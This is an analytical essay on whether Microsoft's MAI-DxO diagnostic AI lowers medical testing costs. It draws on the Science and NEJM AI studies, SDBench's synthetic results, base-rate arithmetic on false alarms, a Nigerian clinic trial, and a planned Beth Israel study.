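GPT-5 supplies most of MAI-DxO's accuracy, so it might seem to explain the lower spending too. A doctor who recognizes a rare disease at once doesn't need to test for ten others, and a model that knows more medicine could likewise stop testing sooner.

Most of the evidence is against this explanation. GPT-5 used alone had the knowledge but still spent the most in the *Science* paper. In the preprint, too, the more accurate models generally spent more. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that across 200 other cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians.

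*MedAction* (2026) compares a model with a version of itself that had further training in working through cases turn by turn. On 100 hard cases, the training raised accuracy from 46 to 70 percent and the average cost of tests from $841 to $1,011 a case, at Medicare rates. The trained model chose less expensive tests at the start, and its running total stayed below the original's through the fourth turn. Its tests cost more overall because it took more turns, 4.1 on average instead of 3.0.

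The training still lowered the cost per correct diagnosis from about $1,830 to $1,440, but it didn't make the model stop sooner. *MedAction* also tested skill at investigating cases more than medical knowledge, and the two may be quite separate. *CDPR* found that models trained on medical text did not get better at deciding which examination to order.

Knowledge probably helps instead by limiting how much accuracy is lost when a budget reduces testing. The tighter budget cut MAI-DxO's bill by 76 percent and its accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, so GPT-5 could usually reach the right answer with the information it still had. Similarly, in the preprint, some language models running without MAI-DxO ordered very few tests and still solved 30 to 50 percent of the cases, compared with 20 percent for the physicians.

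A model with less knowledge might not cope as well. *GraphDx* reports that MAI-DxO's score fell from 8.05 on DeepSeek-V3 to 5.38 on Llama-3.3, a smaller model, and concludes that MAI-DxO depends heavily on the model running it. Microsoft's results are more favorable. MAI-DxO improved accuracy for models from several companies, but Nori and colleagues limit that claim to "sufficiently capable" models, and the gains were for MAI-DxO without a budget. Running the budgeted configuration on a range of weaker models would show how much knowledge a model needs to economize safely.

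Most likely, the budget lowered the cost of testing and GPT-5's knowledge kept the diagnoses accurate. The results would look the same, however, if GPT-5 had memorized the published cases. The newest cases are the best check on this, but the accounts of the *Science* paper don't give the budgeted system's results for them separately.

### Questions under a flat fee

Because a visit has a flat $300 fee, asking more questions in it lowers the cost per question. If all the questions asked before the first test counted as one visit, MAI-DxO paid about $12 per question for 25.5 questions, and the physicians paid about $54 per question for 5.6.

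One way to see whether this explains the saving is to work out how much the extra questions would have to cost to cancel it. MAI-DxO asked 19.9 more questions than the physicians did. Assuming that the budgeted configurations asked as many as the 25.5 reported:

*break-even price per extra question = (physicians' bill − MAI-DxO's bill) ÷ 19.9*

The $2,241 configuration saved $2,484, so each extra question would have to cost about $125. The $1,303 configuration saved $3,422, so each extra question would have to cost about $172.

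Those prices are very high for a question. If half an hour of a doctor's time costs $300, then $125 buys more than 12 minutes, and most questions in the preprint's transcript would take a minute or two to ask and answer. At two minutes each, the extra questions would add about $400 to MAI-DxO's bill. Even at the $54 per question that the physicians effectively paid, the extra questions would add only about $1,070. That would bring the first configuration to about $3,310 and the second to about $2,370, both still well below $4,725.

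The uncertainty about the question counts has little effect on this conclusion. If the budget led MAI-DxO to ask 40 questions instead of 25.5, the break-even price per question for the $2,241 configuration would fall to about $72, which is still high. The saving in the preprint is much easier to erase because it was only $567, which 19.9 extra questions at about $28 each would have used up.

The fee for a new visit when a player returns to questions after a test probably doesn't explain the saving either. Physicians in the preprint asked 6.6 questions in total. If those in *Science* asked a similar number, and 5.6 of them came before the first test, they asked only about one afterward. Their visit fees would then have averaged $600 at most, and removing the extra visit would save them no more than $300.

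A harder problem is that an answer can contain the results of an expensive test. In the transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case, MAI-DxO asked whether she had had any scans in the past few months and what they had found. The Gatekeeper replied with detailed findings from a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis, an abdominal MRI and a chest CT. The visit fee covered all these results. A player who ordered new scans of the same areas would have paid list prices, which could easily exceed $1,303.

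MAI-DxO was right to ask about old scans, and a good doctor would also look for them before ordering new ones. The physicians could have asked too. In practice, though, few patients could describe "hypointense soft-tissue thickening" around their kidneys, and the reports may be at another hospital. A player who asks 25 questions is more likely to ask about old scans than one who asks six. The break-even calculation includes the cost of questions but leaves out the cost of the tests they replace. Microsoft could measure this effect by counting how often each player learned a scan's findings from a question.

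### Made-up test results

If a player orders a test unrelated to the patient's disease, any result the Gatekeeper makes up will usually be normal. The player pays full price and learns little except that one more disease is unlikely.

This raises spending most for players who are pursuing the wrong diagnosis. If a physician suspects an infection in a patient who has a rare cancer, each test for another infection is likely to come back normal and add to the bill. Replacing "Not Available" with synthetic results probably made pursuing a wrong diagnosis more expensive, because players no longer got a hint that the real doctors had investigated something else. GPT-5 alone, which ordered the most, and MAI-DxO without a budget would face the same added cost. The budgeted configurations bought less, so the effect on their spending would be smaller.

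Much of this cost would exist in a hospital too, where most tests for the wrong disease also come back normal. SDBench is unfair to a player only if its synthetic results are less useful than real ones would have been. For example, a real abdominal scan ordered for the wrong reason sometimes reveals an unsuspected tumor. If the Gatekeeper generates a normal scan instead, the player misses that finding and has to keep paying for tests. This would most disadvantage physicians whose habits differ from those of the hospital that published the case, because they would order more tests that the hospital didn't run.

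Real scans also turn up harmless abnormalities that lead to further tests, and a player who gets a neutral synthetic result avoids the cost of those tests. This favors players who order a wide range of tests, so the overall effect of synthetic results on the comparison could favor either MAI-DxO or the physicians.

Synthetic results can also point to the diagnosis, as the synthetic biopsy and leg X-ray results did in the woman's case. A player who departed from the published work-up there got excellent information for the money. This is only one case, but it shows that a test outside the work-up need not be wasted.

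Microsoft should be able to calculate how much MAI-DxO and the physicians each spent on real and on synthetic results. If synthetic results made up a much larger share of the physicians' spending than of MAI-DxO's, and rarely changed what the physicians thought, the Gatekeeper would account for part of the saving.

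## Whether the saving would hold in ordinary care

The budgeted configurations of MAI-DxO saved money on journal cases, all 304 of which ended in a diagnosis serious or instructive enough to publish. In an ordinary clinic, many patients have a cold, a strained back or a worry that proves unfounded, and it is often best to order no tests. The journal cases can't show how much MAI-DxO would spend on these patients, or how much it would cost to follow up their false alarms.

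### Patients with nothing serious

Suppose a clinic gives a $40 blood test to 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the disease it is meant to detect. The test is positive in 18 of those 20. Its false-positive rate is 5 percent, so it is also positive in 49 of the 980 patients without the disease. Everyone with a positive result then has a $2,000 scan, which shows for certain whether they have the disease. The last column of the table shows the same test in a group where half the patients have the disease, which is more like the patients in teaching cases.

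| | Mostly healthy patients | Half have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 500 |
| Correct positive results | 18 | 450 |
| False alarms | 49 | 25 |
| Cost of blood tests | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of follow-up scans | $134,000 | $950,000 |
| Share of the total spent on scans for false alarms | 56% | 5% |
| Total cost per disease found | $9,670 | $2,200 |

In the mostly healthy group, nearly three-quarters of positive results are false, and a $40 test ends up costing the clinic $174 a patient. Finding one case of the disease costs more than four times as much as in the other group, even though the test and its price are the same.

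Whether the saving holds depends largely on how the doctor responds to a positive result. Repeating the blood test for all 67 patients who tested positive would cost $2,680. If the errors were random, the second test would come back negative for all but two or three of the 49 patients with false positives, before anyone paid for a scan. But many false positives aren't random, because some healthy people always have unusual results.

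Five percent is a realistic rate of abnormal results in healthy people, because laboratories usually set the normal range for a blood measurement to cover the middle 95 percent of them. A comprehensive metabolic panel, a very common order, contains 14 measurements. If they varied independently, 51 percent of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result. The true share is lower because the measurements tend to move together. Doctors ignore most small deviations, but an AI system that investigated each one would spend a lot on healthy people.

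Nama and colleagues found a similar problem when they reviewed studies of infants who had a brief, unexplained episode, such as a pause in breathing, and then recovered. Routine tests brought few benefits and often produced false positives, according to the summary in UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026). The reviewers recommended targeting tests at infants with reliable signs of high risk.

SDBench probably produces too few false alarms, because the Gatekeeper's made-up results for irrelevant tests are usually normal. The simulated bill also ends at the diagnosis, so it leaves out follow-up tests, such as a second scan a month later to check a shadow seen on the first.

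The choice of cases may also have shaped MAI-DxO. Microsoft's researchers refined its instructions on cases that always ended in a disease, and its Dr. Hypothesis role always keeps a list of three possible diagnoses. Under Pauker and Kassirer's threshold approach, a doctor should neither test nor treat when disease is unlikely enough. The journal cases almost never require that decision, so a high score on them is no evidence that MAI-DxO would make it well.

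### What the emergency cases add

The 325 emergency cases are closer to ordinary care. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) describes them in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* as common reasons for visiting an American emergency department. MAI-DxO was 1.7 times as accurate as the physicians on these cases, so its advantage in accuracy isn't limited to rare diseases.

It is less clear whether the cases include people who turned out to need little or no care. 박 describes them as emergency admissions, which would normally mean that the hospital kept the patients. Such patients are sicker than most, since the majority of emergency visits in the US end with the patient going home. But the cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database that covers all stays in the emergency department, and its creators call all of those stays admissions. The 325 cases could therefore include patients whom a doctor examined and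 sent home, who would be the best test of whether MAI-DxO orders no tests when none are needed.

The emergency cases add little evidence about cost. The tests GPT-5 ordered for them cost about the same with the panel as without it, which is discouraging, and the published accounts include no results from runs with a budget.

### Language models on 200 routine visits

The *NEJM AI* study behind the 3.2-fold cost difference that Xi reports provides better evidence on routine visits. Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel led it, with Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford and others. They compared care plans written by language models with those of the physicians who treated the patients.

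The researchers gave each model the patient information from 200 anonymized outpatient and emergency notes in MTSamples, a public collection of clinical notes, and asked it for a care plan. Other language models then extracted the orders from the models' and physicians' plans, and the researchers priced the orders at 2026 Medicare rates. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), the main results cover 20 general-purpose models. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) counts 24 systems, including some built for medicine. The medical systems recommended care that was no less costly than the rest, and they were probably the four missing from TechTarget's count.

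| Average per visit | Physicians | General-purpose models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 | 2.5 |
| Remainder, mostly or entirely referrals | $26 | $138 | 5.3 |
| Total | $97 | $314 | 3.2 |

The second row is the total minus the cost of tests. The fairest figure to compare with MAI-DxO's bills is 2.5, because SDBench has no referrals. The model with the lowest costs averaged $209 a visit, more than twice the physicians' total, and the one with the highest averaged $599. The models also recommended nearly twice as many new medications as the physicians, but the researchers priced only tests and referrals.

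Most of the difference in testing came from visits where the physician had ordered no tests, which made up 66.5 percent of all visits. Depending on the model, the AI added tests at 45 to 79 percent of these visits. It usually added screening tests: blood counts, metabolic panels, and tests for cholesterol, diabetes, and thyroid disease. The physicians averaged $71 per patient because they spent nothing on tests for two-thirds of the patients and about $212 each on the rest.

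The researchers also told the models to be cost-conscious or extremely unwilling to spend money. Both instructions lowered the cost, but neither brought it down to the physicians' level.

Some of the additional care may have been worthwhile. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included orders that the physician had missed. No one ran the other tests, so it's impossible to tell from the notes how many would have been wasteful. A physician's note may also leave out tests ordered at an earlier visit or entered elsewhere, which would make the physician's plan look less expensive than it was. If a model wrote "consider a thyroid test", the software that extracted the orders might have counted the suggestion as an order.

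The notes are public, so some may have been in the models' training data. That would probably bring the models' plans closer to the physicians' and make the cost difference look smaller than it is.

Older models had a similar tendency. Healio (2024) reported on a study in which ChatGPT was more likely than emergency physicians to recommend unnecessary care, such as X-rays and antibiotics. The 2026 result matters more, but the similarity suggests that the tendency has persisted across several generations of models.

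### Knowing which tests to avoid

Ignorance of the guidelines probably isn't the cause. *AI Models Curb Low-Value Care Lapses* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a study that tested language models against lists from the Choosing Wisely campaign, in which medical societies name tests and treatments that doctors should think twice about. The best models avoided the inappropriate order in 95 percent of scenarios. Most of the lapses were orders for thyroid ultrasounds.

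Models can avoid 95 percent of inappropriate orders in one study and often add tests where physicians ordered none in another, probably because the tasks were quite different. A scenario built around a Choosing Wisely recommendation involves a known mistake, and the recommendation was almost certainly in the model's training data, whereas a request for a complete care plan contains no such cue. Many of the blood tests that models added in the *NEJM AI* study may not be on any list of tests to avoid for that particular patient, even if they do little good.

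Thyroid tests also show how the two problems can combine. A thyroid blood test was among the models' most common additions in the *NEJM AI* study. If the result is slightly abnormal, the next step might be an ultrasound, the order that models most often got wrong in the Choosing Wisely study. Ultrasound reveals small thyroid lumps in many healthy adults, and nearly all of these lumps are harmless. Yesil warns that one such mistake can lead to biopsies, anxiety and further costs. Neither study followed patients through this sequence, so neither estimates its cost.

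### What could explain the different results

In both the *Science* and *NEJM AI* studies, tests ordered by language models without a budget cost more than those ordered by doctors, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Only the budgeted configurations of MAI-DxO ordered tests that cost less, and no one has published an evaluation of those configurations on routine visits.

Four differences between the studies could matter:

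| Difference | *Science*, hard cases | *NEJM AI* | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Difficult published cases | Routine and emergency visits | Partly, with the emergency cases |
| Form of advice | One step at a time, with results | One complete plan | Partly, on hard cases |
| Limit on spending | A budget in some configurations | At most an instruction to economize | Budgets on hard cases only |
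| What physicians knew | The same typed answers as the AI | They had treated the patient | Partly, in a study in Nigeria |

Whether the saving would hold in ordinary care probably depends most on the mix of patients. The physicians in the *NEJM AI* study saved money mainly by deciding that a patient needed no tests, a skill that is nearly useless on SDBench's hard cases.

A rough calculation shows how routine visits could cancel the saving. Suppose MAI-DxO saved $2,484 on each hard case, as the $2,241 configuration did, but added $105 of tests to each routine visit, as the average model did in the *NEJM AI* study. The saving would cover the extra tests only if at least 4 percent of patients were as difficult to diagnose as a journal case. But the $105 is at Medicare rates and the $2,484 is at list prices. If list prices were three times Medicare's, the share would have to be at least 11 percent.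 Few clinics see such patients that often. A hospital could avoid the problem by using MAI-DxO only on cases that had stumped its doctors.

It is harder to judge how the form of the advice would affect the cost. A model that has to write a complete plan at once can't wait for the result of a cheap test before ordering an expensive one. Microsoft's researchers came close to testing this when they limited MAI-DxO to one request at a time, which lowered its costs on the 56 newest cases by about a fifth. On healthy patients, however, working step by step might raise the cost, because a system that sees the results can order more tests after a false alarm.

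A budget that suits hard cases would hardly reduce testing at routine visits. The average model in the *NEJM AI* study recommended $176 of tests, or about $530 if list prices are three times Medicare's. MAI-DxO's average bill was $1,303 even under the tighter of its budgets, so that budget would have allowed most of those tests. The limit would have to be much lower for patients who are probably well, and someone would have to identify those patients before any testing. The physicians in the *NEJM AI* study were making that same judgment when they ordered nothing.

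### Second opinions at two Nigerian clinics

The physicians in the *NEJM AI* study had also seen their patients, while the models had only a note. The working paper *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that matters, using 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025.

Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and sometimes work where there is no doctor. The health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model, and could then revise it. The researchers had written the model's instructions partly to discourage excessive testing. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual care, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan.

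The researchers also offered tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician hadn't ordered them. They therefore had real results for tests that the patient's own doctor had decided against, which SDBench and the *NEJM AI* study both lack.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
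| Tested under health workers' first plans | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Tested under plans revised after AI advice | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Tested under physicians' plans | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Health workers had been ordering far too many malaria tests for the dry season, and after the advice they ordered fewer. They also added 27 anemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one test of each kind was positive. As with MAI-DxO's panel, the effect on spending seems to depend on how much testing there would have been otherwise.

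Abaluck and colleagues take the anemia result as a sign that the model was poor at choosing whom to test, because testing everyone with symptoms found anemia in 11 percent. That may be right, but 27 tests are too few to be sure. At a rate of 11 percent, about three positives would be expected, but chance alone would produce one or none about one time in five.

The physicians also tested too little in some cases. They ordered tests for so few of the patients with anemia that they missed more than nine in ten cases. The physicians in the *NEJM AI* study may also have spent too little on some patients, so an AI system shouldn't necessarily aim to match their $97. A very cheap test can be worth ordering even if its success rate is low. Abaluck and colleagues put the cost of a urine test at 50 cents, although they note that the patient's time and the risk of unnecessary antibiotics could outweigh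 the benefit of testing.

To test whether the model just lacked information, the researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and generated the advice again. Laboratory test suggestions that would bring the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to about 0.47 per patient, and those that would move it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Missing information therefore explains part of the disagreement over tests, but most of the disagreement remained. A physician's written description still leaves out some of what the physician saw, so the comparison probably understates the value of examining the patient.

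Aran and colleagues argue that a clinician who has seen the patient should decide which of an AI system's suggestions to follow. That safeguard was weak in Kano, where health workers adopted 45 percent of the suggested changes to laboratory tests. Of the changes they adopted, 43 percent moved the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 40 percent of all suggested changes to tests, so the health workers were hardly better than chance at picking the good ones. Fully trained doctors might do better, but they would also be busy, and accepting a suggested blood test takes less effort than explaining why a patient doesn't need it.

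In the paper, academic doctors who read the notes from 59 of the visits also found errors in noticeably fewer of the plans written with AI advice, but the physicians who had examined those patients saw no clear improvement. The academic doctors may have been better judges, particularly of long-term risks such as high blood pressure. But AI advice can make a plan look more thorough on paper without making it better for the patient.

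### The study at Beth Israel Deaconess

Microsoft has arranged to study MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. 박 reports that the study will cover the emergency department and other hospital settings and is meant to test whether the system can be used in practice. It is unclear whether the study has begun. 박 wrote on October 23, 2026 that it had, while EconoTimes described it a day later as planned. Both could be true if the partners had started work but not yet enrolled patients.

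Neither account describes the study's design or mentions whether the researchers will measure spending. A study that compared only diagnoses would not show whether the saving holds in ordinary care.

The study's design will matter as much as the choice of measure. Hospitals often begin by running an AI system silently, recording its recommendations while doctors treat patients as usual. This is safe, and it would show how often MAI-DxO recommends tests for people whom doctors send home. But when the system recommends a test that nobody runs, it has no result to use in its next step, so the researchers would have to stop there or make one up, as the Gatekeeper does. A trial that randomly assigned patients to doctors with or without MAI-DxO would avoid this problem, and could also count return visits, repeat scans and biopsies over the following months.

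Such a trial would have to be large because medical bills vary so much. Suppose the average patient's tests cost $1,000, with a standard deviation of $2,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent saving, the researchers would need about 1,600 patients in each group. A busy emergency department could recruit that many, but a small pilot study could easily miss a real saving or increase.

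MIMIC-IV-ED, the source of the 325 emergency cases, also comes from Beth Israel. That would make it easier to check whether the simulation predicted what happened with real patients, but both sets of results would reflect the patients and testing habits of one teaching hospital.

### Whether others can check the costs

Outside researchers wouldn't have to wait for the trial if they had Microsoft's tools. In October 2026, the release of SDBench's evaluation code and cost-estimation algorithm was still a plan, with no date given.

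With those tools, researchers could run the experiment that neither the *Science* nor the *NEJM AI* study included. They could turn the 200 routine notes into SDBench cases and give them to language models with and without a budgeted panel, at the same prices. They would need to change the Gatekeeper so that healthy patients sometimes had abnormal results, at the known rate for each test, and keep counting costs until the player had resolved those results. They would also need a working copy of MAI-DxO, which the planned release doesn't seem to include. *GraphDx* has already run a version of it on DeepSeek-V3, so this omission need not prevent the experiment.
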